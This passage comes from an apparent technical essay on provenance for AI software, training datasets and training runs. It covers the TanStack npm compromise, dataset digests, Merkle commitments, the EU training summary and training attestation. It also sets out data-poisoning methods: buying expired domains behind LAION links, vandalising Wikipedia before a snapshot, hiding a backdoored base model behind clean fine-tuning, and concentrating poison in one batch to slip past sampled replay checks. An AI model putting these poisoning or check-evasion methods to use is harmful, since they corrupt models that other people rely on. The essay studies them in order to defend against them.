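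The alarm also depended on a mistake by the attacker. According to TanStack, the tests failed because the malware broke them. A more careful attacker would have avoided breaking them, and the malicious versions would then have come from a successful run. Checking the outcome of a run is worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but a consumer shouldn't count on the next attacker making the same mistake.

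Checking for the expected branch would have helped more with the malicious npm packages from Red Hat that Proulx (2026) examined, which also carried valid provenance. npm's settings for these packages named a workflow file but no branch, so the attacker could run the workflow from a throwaway branch without touching the protected main one. The provenance correctly recorded the throwaway branch, and the fault was that nobody checked it, which is close to the opposite of what happened at TanStack.

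Producers can close that gap themselves. npm's settings include an optional field for a GitHub environment, a named set of release rules that can limit publishing to the main branch. Arrange Act Assert notes that many maintainers leave the field blank. Such a limit would not have protected TanStack, because the malicious runs were on the main branch.

### What GitHub, npm and TanStack changed

heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack removed the dangerous trigger and turned off its caches. In June 2026, GitHub made the shared cache read-only for workflows that outsiders can trigger, which closes the route from a stranger's pull request to the release job for other projects too. It also made the standard checkout step refuse a fork's code under the dangerous triggers unless the project opts out. Neither change stops malicious code already running inside a release job from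 reaching the token.

Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, addresses that problem more directly. TanStack had complained that nobody reviews individual releases once a maintainer sets up trusted publishing. Under staged publishing, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Since September, the maintainer can approve it only after npm has scanned it for malware. The 84 versions published with a stolen OIDC token would have waited for approval, and TanStack's maintainers would have had good reason to question them because they came from a failed run. But staged publishing is optional, and it works only if the maintainer reviews each release before approving it.

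On the consumer's side, version 12 of npm no longer runs installation scripts by default and blocks dependencies that point directly to a Git repository, both of which the TanStack malware relied on. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits until a release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. Three days would have been more than enough in May, when the outside researcher found the malware in half an hour. Security companies scan new packages without waiting for anyone to install them, so discovery during the delay doesn't depend on other people becoming victims.

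A laboratory that publishes a package such as `heron-client` can also split its release workflow into two jobs. The first builds and tests the package without permission to request a publishing token. The second, which is very short, has that permission and publishes the result. Malware in a test library can't steal the token because it runs in the first job, which never has one. The malware can still alter the package before the first job passes it to the second.

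## Records of what a training dataset contains

Anyone can read the source code commit named in the provenance for `heron-client`. The main input to Heron-8B is a dataset, which is harder to inspect because it may run to billions of records and the laboratory may not be allowed to publish it. Outsiders often have only a record of what such a dataset contains.

A dataset is a collection of files, so OMS can sign one in the same way as a model. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) proposed listing models, datasets and related files in a single manifest. With further records of which data each model used, a company could find every model trained on a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned. But as with a model, the signature shows only that the files have not changed since they were signed, and people usually want to know more than that about data.

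### Bytes, sources, rights and processing

Suppose the laboratory calls its dataset `heron-web` and makes four claims about it.

| Claim | What the laboratory states | What a digest can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | This is the dataset with digest d1f7... | The whole claim, for anyone who has the data |
| Sources | The text came from these 40,000 websites in March | Nothing, unless someone else kept copies of the same pages |
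| Rights | The laboratory may train on all of it | Nothing |
| Processing | A program removed duplicates and email addresses | Whether a rerun gives the same result, for anyone who has the program and the raw data |

Digests work well for verifying that two copies of a dataset have identical bytes. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which presents a photo dataset for detecting dog droppings, encourages papers to cite the digest of their data so that other researchers can check they have the same version. However, the check fails even if someone has only shuffled the records or compressed the files differently.

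Rights are the hardest of the four to verify. For *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) collected 12.4 million images that museums, Wikimedia Commons and other sources had marked as free of copyright. They searched the labels that Wikimedia users had added and dropped images whose labels suggested otherwise. They then compared the images' web addresses with a registry of about 2 billion addresses that owners had withdrawn from AI training, and found no matches. Despite these checks, the dataset still relies on the sources having marked the images correctly. An owner can also withdraw permission later without changing the image's digest.

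### Datasets published as lists of web addresses

Many image datasets contain links to images rather than the images themselves, because of copyright, privacy and the cost of storage. The non-profit group LAION publishes some of the largest, and its *Questions, answered* explains that they consist of captions and links to pictures elsewhere on the web.

Some image datasets are lists of pairs (uᵢ, cᵢ), where uᵢ is an address and cᵢ a caption. The publisher found image xᵢ at uᵢ when it made the list. Someone who downloads the dataset a year later gets whatever is at uᵢ that day, which may be a different image xᵢ′. A signature over the list protects the addresses and captions but not the images.

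*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this. Some of the domains in these lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve new images from the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or another dataset, COYO-700M.

In a test on their own machines, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, only 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong category in 60% of attempts. They had to pick images whose captions suited the attack, and the domains hosting those images cost up to $1,000 in total, so the $60 figure covers access but not a working attack.

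The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. More than 800 downloads over six months could have been poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

These prices and percentages date from 2022 and 2023. Since then, six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined have added a digest for each image, but three large datasets released after the warning came without digests. Publishing datasets as links also remains common. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading part of Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs distributed as links. Many links were dead, and some servers returned error pages disguised as images. The download program accepted only complete files, but a complete file may not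 be the picture that people labelled.

### What per-image digests catch and what they break

With a digest for each image, the list becomes a set of triples (uᵢ, cᵢ, hᵢ), where hᵢ = H(xᵢ). The downloading program hashes the file it receives, xᵢ′, and discards it if H(xᵢ′) ≠ hᵢ. An attacker who buys the domain can then remove images from the dataset but can't replace them. SHA-256 digests for 5.8 billion images would take up about 186 gigabytes, compared with 240 terabytes for the images at reduced size.

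The check also rejects harmless changes. Websites shrink, crop and re-encode their pictures, and each of these changes the digest. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, and downloaded it again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their digests. Enforcing the check would have left only a third of the dataset. The losses are also unlikely to be random, since a site that re-encodes its pictures tends to change all of them at once.

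A perceptual hash, which gives similar results for images that look alike, would keep most of these pictures, and COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can alter an image to poison a model without changing its perceptual hash, so these hashes help find accidental changes but offer little protection against deliberate ones.

Many downloads probably go unchecked. The most popular program for downloading image datasets, *img2dataset*, can compare digests, but its PyPI page says this option is off by default. The program computes and saves a SHA-256 digest of every image it receives, so the digests can be compared later. The saved images can't be used for this comparison because the program resizes them by default.

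It is also unclear which hash function protects LAION's data. Carlini and colleagues reported SHA-256, while LAION (2024) refers to MD5. MD5 would still stop someone who buys an expired domain, but not someone who supplied the original image after preparing a second image with the same hash.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew the dataset. LAION then compared its stored digests with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. LAION says the digests also keep unknown images out of the revised dataset, but only for people who turn on the digest check.

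A digest doesn't protect against data that was already bad when the publisher computed the digest. Many language datasets use snapshots of Wikipedia, which are made by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker could vandalise an article minutes before it was copied. Editors would soon undo the change on the site, but the snapshot would keep it and still match its digest. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. They propose delaying each snapshot's release and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime.

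Publishers can avoid changing links by hosting the images themselves, which Meyer and colleagues could do because their images are in the public domain. But hosted datasets change too. When a user flags an image in Public Domain 12M, the maintainers may replace it with a similar one. The maintainers of *MONET* (2026), an image dataset on Hugging Face, expect to issue updates when people ask for pictures of themselves to be removed. A consumer who has pinned the old digest will keep the removed images or keep looking for them. Publishers therefore need to explain what changed in each new version.

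### Committing to a private dataset

A laboratory that can't publish its dataset can still commit to it by publishing a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. If the laboratory computes that value with a Merkle tree, which Sentry uses for weights and Rekor for signatures, it can later prove that a particular record is in the dataset.

Suppose `heron-web` has only eight records, x₁ to x₈. For each one, the laboratory picks a long random number rᵢ and computes hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ xᵢ). Then it hashes the results in pairs until one digest, R, is left:

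```
                  R
          /               \
          e               f
      /       \       /       \
      a       b       c       d
     / \     / \     / \     / \
    h1  h2  h3  h4  h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), e = H(a ‖ b), R = H(e ‖ f), and so on. The laboratory signs R, publishes it and keeps everything else private.

Later, a newspaper asks whether one of its articles is in the dataset. It is record 6, so the laboratory sends the newspaper r₆ and the three digests h₅, d and e. The newspaper already has the article and computes:

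1. h₆ = H(r₆ ‖ x₆)
2. c = H(h₅ ‖ h₆)
3. f = H(c ‖ d)
4. R = H(e ‖ f)

If the result equals the signed R, the article was in the dataset when the laboratory committed to it. The laboratory can't feasibly produce such a path for a record that it added afterwards. The newspaper has seen h₅ but can't use it to test guesses about record 5, because it doesn't know r₅. As in Rekor's log, the proof stays short as the tree grows, and for a billion records its digests take up only 960 bytes with SHA-256. (Real systems also mark records and inner digests differently before hashing, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

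Proving that an article is absent is harder. A path reveals only what is at one position, and the article could be at any of the other seven. The laboratory could reveal all eight records, but then the dataset would no longer be private.

The usual solution is to sort the records by their digests and build the tree in that order, without the random numbers. Say the eight digests begin 03, 17, 2a, 4c, 61, 88, b5 and e0, and the digest of the newspaper's article begins 70. If the article were in the dataset, its digest would be between 61 and 88. The laboratory shows that these two are in positions 5 and 6, so there is no record between them.

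This proof has two weaknesses. The newspaper learns the digests of two other records and can test guesses against them. It also has to trust that the whole tree is sorted, because a laboratory that had hidden the article in position 2 could give the same proof. Either an auditor with access to every digest would have to check the order, or the laboratory would need a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement about data without showing the data but takes much more computation.

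Even a sound proof of absence covers only one exact sequence of bytes. If the laboratory's software removed the page menu or a single comma, the cleaned article has a different digest, and the laboratory can truthfully prove that the original is absent. A proof of presence avoids this problem because the laboratory can show the newspaper the cleaned version. In copyright disputes, Merkle proofs are therefore far better at confirming that a work is in a dataset than at ruling it out.

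The laboratory could also show one root to the newspaper and another to a regulator. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of dataset entries, modelled on the one for web certificates, to expose publishers who give different people different data. A similar log of signed roots would expose a laboratory that shows different people different roots for a private dataset. It wouldn't reveal whether the laboratory left records out of the commitment or trained on other data.

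### What the main record formats sign

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed its signed records, called Content Credentials, for photographs and video. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to training data. The credential contains a single hash if the dataset is one file, or a list of addresses with a hash for each if it has many files, much like the protected image lists above. Images in the dataset can also have their own credentials, for example from a camera. C2PA recommends separate records for the training, test and evaluation parts, because an attacker can also harm a model by changing how the data is divided or ordered.

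The signature covers the whole record, including statements about sources or permitted uses, but it protects the data only through the hashes. A credential that gives an address without a hash has the same weakness as a plain list of links. One of C2PA's examples uses SHA-1 for a file, although researchers produced two files with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017. C2PA also overstates the protection when it suggests that a model trained on protected data and software can make "secure predictions", because poisoned images can have a valid credential too.

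Most such records depend on the producer's honesty. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) borrows C2PA's techniques but creates the records while the data is being processed instead of afterwards. It lists producers who misdeclare their inputs among the threats. Recording each step as it happens leaves less opportunity to rewrite the history, but the raw data may arrive already mislabelled.

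Croissant is a format for describing datasets so that software can find and load them. Google Research's *Croissant* announcement lists Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML as supporting it from version 1.0. In version 1.1, MLCommons (2026), the industry body behind the format, added machine-readable provenance and usage policies, so that a program can reject data whose licence or consent terms don't allow the intended use. According to the ODI, a British non-profit that works on data, the new adopters include Common Crawl, whose copies of the web are a basic source of training data for many language models.

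A Croissant file can include digests but is not a signature, so anyone who can edit it can change the licence and the digests together. The laboratory can prevent this by listing the Croissant file in its OMS manifest, so that one signature covers both the data and the description.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, created its Data Provenance Standards for businesses that exchange data. The standards define a common set of fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted use, such as who issued it, how they collected it, and what licence and consent apply. Buyers can compare suppliers more easily when all of them fill in the same fields, but the standards don't supply evidence that the entries are true.

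| Record | Ties the record to exact bytes | Describes sources and rights | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS manifest | Yes | No | Yes |
| C2PA credential | Yes, where it includes hashes | If the producer adds them | Yes |
| Croissant file | If it includes digests | Yes | Only if the publisher signs it separately |
| Data Provenance Standards | No | Yes | Only if the supplier signs it separately |
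| EU training summary | No | In broad terms | No |

### The EU's public summary of training content

The last row of the table describes the only record that a law requires. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template, a six-page form. It covers the model and its provider, then each kind of data source (public datasets, private ones, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data), and finally copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that providers must list the websites that supplied the most data.

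The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

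Providers were slow to comply. Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 by 7 August. On its own scale, the lab graded them about C on average for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Mätzler reported in December, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the AI Office had sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

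The most telling gap is that most providers say they used Common Crawl but not which version. Common Crawl publishes a separate, dated copy of the web for each crawl, so knowing the version would let a website's owner check whether their pages were in it. The lab also found no provider that named the specific websites it had crawled itself. Providers can reply that the Act asks for a summary that is comprehensive "instead of technically detailed". This is a fair defence against having to list every page, but naming the Common Crawl version would add only one line.

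Nobody routinely compares the summaries with the data. WilmerHale notes that the European Commission won't audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of experts. Because a summary contains no digest, a provider could also change the dataset without changing the summary. The laboratory could fix this by adding the signed root of `heron-web` to its summary. The root would reveal nothing about the records, but in a dispute the laboratory would have to answer using the dataset it had committed to.

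## Provenance for a training run

A signed root for `heron-web` fixes the contents of the dataset, but it doesn't show that the laboratory trained Heron-8B on it. That requires a record of the training run. Build provenance is the obvious template for what the record should contain, since training turns code and data into weights much as a build turns source code into a package. But it is a poor guide to how anyone could check the record.

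### What the record has to name

| Field | Entry for Heron-8B | What a gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The commit of the training code and a digest of the libraries around it | A tampered library |
| Data | The digest of `heron-web`, before and after cleaning | Extra or replaced text |
| Starting point | The digest of a base model, or the rule for generating random weights | A backdoor in the earlier weights |
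| Architecture and tokenizer | Digests of both | A change in how the model reads text |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps | A run that stopped early to save money |
| Random seeds | The numbers that determine the initial weights and the order of the data | A harmful data order that somebody chose |
| Hardware | Processor types, drivers and firmware | The reason a rerun gives different weights |
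| Checkpoints | Digests of the weights saved during the run, with a note of each restart | An edit halfway through |
| Builder | The system that ran the job and signs the record | Who is vouching for the other fields |

The subject of the record is the digest of the finished weights. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list, with digests of the architecture, dataset, training settings, tokenizer and finished weights, plus a signed report from the graphics processor about its own configuration. It leaves out checkpoints, which is reasonable for a run of a few hours, but in a run of several weeks someone with access to the storage could replace a checkpoint just before a restart.

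### Why consumers can't rerun the training

An independent rebuild would have exposed the TanStack malware, but the same check is impractical for Heron-8B. A large run can take weeks, and repeating it costs about as much as the original. Outsiders would also need the private dataset. During a long run, machines fail and staff restart the job from a checkpoint or adjust the learning rate, so one "build" may consist of dozens of jobs.

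Even someone with the money and data to repeat a training run would probably get different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a difference in the last digit spreads through the weights. The digests of the two models then don't match, even if nobody tampered with either run. A mismatch is a sign of tampering in a reproducible software build, but it may not be one in a model.

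*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of ways to check AI computations, mentions systems that remove this variation so that several providers can run the same job and compare results. This works if at least one provider is honest, but somebody has to pay for the extra runs.

Most consumers therefore depend on evidence collected during the run. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

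| Evidence | What it adds | Whom the consumer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's signed statement | A claim that the producer can't disown | The producer |
| A record signed by the training platform | A witness outside the producer's team | The platform's operator |
| Hardware attestation | Measurements that the operator's software can't alter | The processor makers, and anyone who can physically reach the machines |
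| A transcript with sampled replays | A check that the recorded steps lead to the weights | The program that does the checking |
| A cryptographic proof | A check of every step | The mathematics, and whoever wrote down the statement to prove |

### The producer's signed word

The laboratory can fill in every field of the provenance record and sign it. A dishonest one can leave out a dataset or invent the whole record, and the signature will still be valid. The signature is useful mainly after a leak or a lawsuit, when it shows who made the false claim.

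*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for such statements. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and submission doesn't imply the IETF's approval. This one is dated 31 March 2026 and was due to expire on 2 October unless a new version replaced it.

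Sharif's format links a series of signed records, each containing the hash of the one before:

training data → weights → quantized weights (optional) → deployment → each output

The data record contains the root of a Merkle tree over the documents, the number of documents, and fields for licences and for screening against poisoned text. The weights record contains a digest of the weights, the number of parameters and the hash of the data record. The deployment record introduces a key for one running copy of the model. That key signs every answer together with a digest of the prompt, so the provider can't later deny having given the answer.

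Sharif describes the result as an "unbroken chain" from training data to output, but the chain includes no evidence of the training itself. The weights record has no fields for code, hyperparameters, seeds or checkpoints, only a label for the run. A dishonest laboratory could train on pirated books and then put the hash of a clean dataset's record next to the weights, and every hash and signature would match. The `all_licensed` field is equally weak, because the laboratory only has to write "true". A provider that controls the answer-signing key could also sign answers from a cheaper model with the digest of the expensive one. The deployment record can include a hardware attestation, which could make this harder, but the attestation covers only the machine that runs the model and so provides no evidence about training.

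Another draft on the IETF's site, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines standard claims about the integrity of a model's parameters and the provenance of its training data. Standard claims help software compare statements from different producers, but the statements can still be false.

### How an inventory differs

Companies often ask suppliers for a bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for software. CycloneDX calls its machine learning version an ML-BOM, and SPDX has an AI profile. Spoczynski and colleagues distinguish these inventories from build provenance.

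An ML-BOM for Heron-8B could list the model, `heron-web`, the software libraries and their licences. If one of those libraries turns out to have a security flaw, a company can search its inventories for every model that depends on it. But if the laboratory trained Heron-8B twice from the same components and an intruder tampered with the second run, the list of components would be the same for both runs. A provenance record describes one run and the weights it produced.

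In practice, inventories and build provenance overlap. SPDX's AI profile has a field for hyperparameters, and SPDX has a separate profile for builds. Both CycloneDX and SPDX have fields for digests, and a producer can sign the finished file, so Sharif goes too far in saying that the formats provide no cryptographic verification. Even so, a signed inventory shows only what its author says is in the model.

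### A record signed by the training platform

If the laboratory rents a training service, the service can write and sign the record. The laboratory submits its code, data and settings, and the service hashes them, runs the job and signs the digests with a key that the laboratory can't use. SLSA's higher build levels rely on the same separation. Spoczynski and colleagues report that some people are starting to use SLSA for fine-tuning.

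The laboratory can no longer claim a different dataset after the run, but it can still cheat in several ways:

- It can submit a poisoned dataset under an innocent name, since the service records the digest without judging the contents.
- Its training program can download more text during the run, unless the service blocks or logs network access.
- It can train a backdoored model elsewhere, submit it as the base model and fine-tune it briefly on clean data. The record of the fine-tuning will be accurate.

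None of this requires help from the service. A laboratory that runs its own cluster is also its own platform, so the platform's signature adds little to the laboratory's word. The signature still helps against a single dishonest employee who can't access the signing key.

### How hardware attestation works

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator can't read or change through software. Intel TDX does this for a whole virtual machine. For Heron-8B, the process would be roughly as follows:

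1. The processor hashes the software as it loads it into the protected area.
2. The software hashes the dataset, trains the model and hashes the weights.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash of the software and the digests that the software computed.
4. The consumer checks that the signature leads back to the processor's maker and that the software is a version they accept.

The report shows which program ran, what data it read and what weights it produced. The operator can't edit the digests afterwards, because the signing key never leaves the processor's protected hardware.

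### Atlas

Atlas, the framework by Spoczynski and colleagues that uses C2PA's record format, applies this method to a model's whole lifecycle. It has three main parts. An attestation client runs beside each job and records what the job reads and writes. A transparency log stores the signed records and "golden values", the expected digests of known good artifacts and system components. A verification service checks the records against those values and the consumer's requirements.

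| Stage | What the client records |
|---|---|
| Data processing | Digests of the source data and the result, with the changes and cleaning steps between them |
| Training | Digests of the dataset and the model, with changes to weights, hyperparameters and configuration |
| Evaluation | Digests of the model, the test data and the results |
| Deployment | The digest of the model that goes into service |

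At the end of each operation, the client signs its record with a key generated in the protected area. The record also describes the hardware and software environment, E, and contains the hash of the record behind each input. For Heron-8B, the first two records would look roughly like this:

A₁ = signed { H(raw text), H(`heron-web`), E₁ }

A₂ = signed { H(`heron-web`), H(weights), E₂, H(A₁) }

A verifier starts from the weights, finds A₂, uses it to find A₁, and continues as far back as their policy requires. A₂ provides the link missing from Sharif's draft because it comes from a client that observed the training job rather than from someone who filled in a form afterwards.

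The prototype runs on Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs, and uses Intel TDX and a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it on two fine-tuning projects. The main one took BERT, a small language model, from fine-tuning to deployment. The other ran on Intel Xeon CPUs and adapted a program that ranks search results, with versions based on two models of about 2 billion parameters each.

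Training took less than 8% longer in all tests, and most of the extra time went into generating the records. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary, and they don't report running times or dataset sizes. The 8% figure is encouraging for small jobs on one machine, but we can infer little from it about a run on thousands of GPUs.

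Atlas also guards the transfer of data between CPU and GPU, but it can't attest what happens on the GPU, where nearly all the training of large models takes place. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas hashes each dataset file as a whole, so if the training program later reads samples from an unprotected disk, someone can change them between the hashing and the reading.

Spoczynski and colleagues also say that the log enables detection of undeclared inputs, but this holds only for inputs that the client can observe.

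### Training on protected GPUs

PAL\*M closes the first two gaps by combining Intel TDX with NVIDIA's H100, a GPU that has its own protected mode. The software hashes each record dᵢ, joined to its position i, at the moment it reads it, and multiplies the results:

M = Π h(dᵢ ‖ i) mod q

As with Sentry's sums, the order of reading doesn't affect the result. Including the position prevents an attacker from swapping records on the disk.

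Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on a collection of books. The run took 401 minutes without the measurements and 425 minutes with them, an increase of 6%. When the dataset fitted into protected memory, a single hash at the start was enough, and the added time fell to about three seconds. For fine-tuning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, hashing each record added about 1 to 2% to the running time.

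These figures leave out the overhead of the protected mode, because the comparison runs used it too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured that overhead on a machine with eight B200 GPUs, a newer type. Training performance fell by 10 to 13%, entirely because traffic between GPUs was encrypted. Together, the two studies suggest a total overhead below 20% on a single machine. Neither measured training across many machines, which large runs require, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs for such runs to future work.

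*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a partial alternative for owners of older GPUs. A protected CPU program holds the model, leaves the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and recomputes a random part of the GPU's work to catch errors.

Attestation limits a dishonest producer only if someone has read the program that the software digest identifies. A training program that deliberately plants a backdoor still produces a valid attestation report. Attestation also doesn't stop a producer from using poisoned data or a backdoored base model.

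Physical access is a more basic problem. Atlas and PAL\*M both exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their threat models, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) noted that NVIDIA didn't claim its protected mode was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. These designs mainly protect a laboratory from the company that runs its machines. If the consumer distrusts a laboratory that owns its machines, the laboratory has the physical access that the designs assume an attacker lacks. Hardware attestation is more convincing when the laboratory rents from a cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat.

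### Replaying a sample of the steps

Training consists of many small updates. Step t takes the weights Wₜ, some bookkeeping values sₜ and a batch of data Bₜ, and computes

(Wₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(Wₜ, sₜ, Bₜ)

Someone who has the inputs to a training step can recompute it without repeating the rest of the run. *OVIG* (2026) describes an earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, in which the producer saves intermediate states and a list of batches so that a verifier can replay selected updates. Saving and sending those states takes a lot of storage and bandwidth for a large model.

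The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of that expense. At every step, a checking program on the producer's machine records short fingerprints of the weights, the bookkeeping values and the batch, before and after the update. After this recording, a hash computed partly from a secret determines whether the step is replayed, so the producer can't cheat only on the steps that will go unchecked. The replay uses the same compiled program on the same machine, which largely avoids the rounding problem. Outsiders can check the resulting signed transcript without a GPU cluster.

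The method works on models large enough to be useful. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, training a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

If the program replays each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is about

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01, the chance of detection is 63% for 100 false steps and over 99% for 500. Liu and Sharma report that a producer who adds enough undeclared text to poison a model is almost certain to be caught, but they spread that text evenly over the run. A producer who put it all in one large batch would have only a 1% chance of being caught. They don't test whether text concentrated in this way would poison the model.

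The greater weakness is the checking program. Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes a cryptographically secure way to show that the program ran correctly. To save time, the practical version uses an obfuscated program instead, and Liu and Sharma assume that the producer can't extract its secrets or imitate it. A producer who did either could forge an entire transcript, and producers have plenty of time to try because the program runs on their own machines. For now, I would rank this protection below a hardware key, though the checking program could presumably run inside protected hardware.

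### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private data. The producer commits to the weights and data, rewrites the training step as a large set of equations, and proves that the committed values satisfy all of them. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, and each entry of a product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random questions, and a false claim has almost no chance of passing them all. The verifier doesn't need special hardware and doesn't have to trust the producer's machines.

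The producer has to do the extra computation that proofs require. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on one A100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a 1,000-step fine-tuning job would take almost three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cuts this to 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, though Xia and colleagues list no model size for it.

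Fine-tuning proofs are therefore practical when the stakes are high, but pretraining proofs are not. If proving a pretraining run also took a thousand times as long as the run itself, a one-month run would take more than 80 years to prove on the same machines. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 proposal to use dedicated hardware for such proofs, which they describe as a sketch.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids that computation by proving how well the finished model predicts a text. The producer first commits to the weights, and an auditor then chooses the text. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, however long the training lasted. Despite the name, which stands for a proof of training, the result doesn't show which data or code produced the weights. It could still help the newspaper that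 wants to know about its article, because unusually good predictions of a text suggest that the model has memorised it.

A producer can't fake a step in a sound proof of training, but the proof covers only the calculation its equations describe. Current systems round the weights to integers or fixed-point numbers first, so the producer has to train in that form or show separately how the proved model relates to the released one. The producer still chooses the data and the starting weights.

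### What a perfect record leaves open

If the laboratory could prove every step of Heron-8B's training, from random weights to the final file, the consumer would know that the model came from the dataset with digest d1f7..., but not whether that dataset was harmless. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data".

Poisoned text can be very hard to find. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. In a dataset of 15 million documents, the size in Sharif's example, that is one in 60,000. An honest laboratory could miss all of them and still sign an accurate record of the dataset. Sharif's format has a field for the number of documents that screening flagged, but a zero there may only mean that the screening method didn't recognise the poison.

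The record also can't show that the training code does what its developers intended. If a mistake in the code makes the model leak private data, the record will still contain a correct digest of that code.

Many models are trained from existing weights. A company that fine-tunes Heron-8B can prove every step of its own work and still know nothing about how the laboratory made the original weights.

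## Linking a quantized or fine-tuned model to its source

Even a perfect record of Heron-8B's training covers only the files that the laboratory released, and many people run modified copies. The original weights take up about 16 gigabytes, so someone with an ordinary laptop downloads the volunteer's quantized copy, which takes up about 5. The copy's digest isn't in the laboratory's manifest, so the laboratory's signature doesn't cover it. A consumer who requires that signature has to reject the copy, even if the volunteer did everything correctly.

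The most convincing way to link the two files is to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes.

### How quantization works

Quantization software divides the weights into small blocks. For each block it stores one scale, and for each weight a small whole number, called a code. When the model runs, the software multiplies the two to get an approximate weight. The software picks a scale by trying several and keeping the one with the smallest error. Here are two candidates for a block of three weights (real blocks are larger, and most formats are more elaborate):

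| Original weight | Code and result at scale 0.050 | Code and result at scale 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 6, giving 0.300 | 7, giving 0.315 |
| −0.12 | −2, giving −0.100 | −3, giving −0.135 |
| 0.07 | 1, giving 0.050 | 2, giving 0.090 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.00090 | 0.00065 |

The software would choose 0.045. Many publishers also supply an importance matrix, a set of statistics collected by running the model on sample text. It makes errors in the most important weights count for more, which can change the scale the software chooses.

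### Reproducible builds

Software developers have worked on the same problem for more than a decade. Most people who use an open-source program install a compiled copy and can't tell whether it matches the source code. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy.

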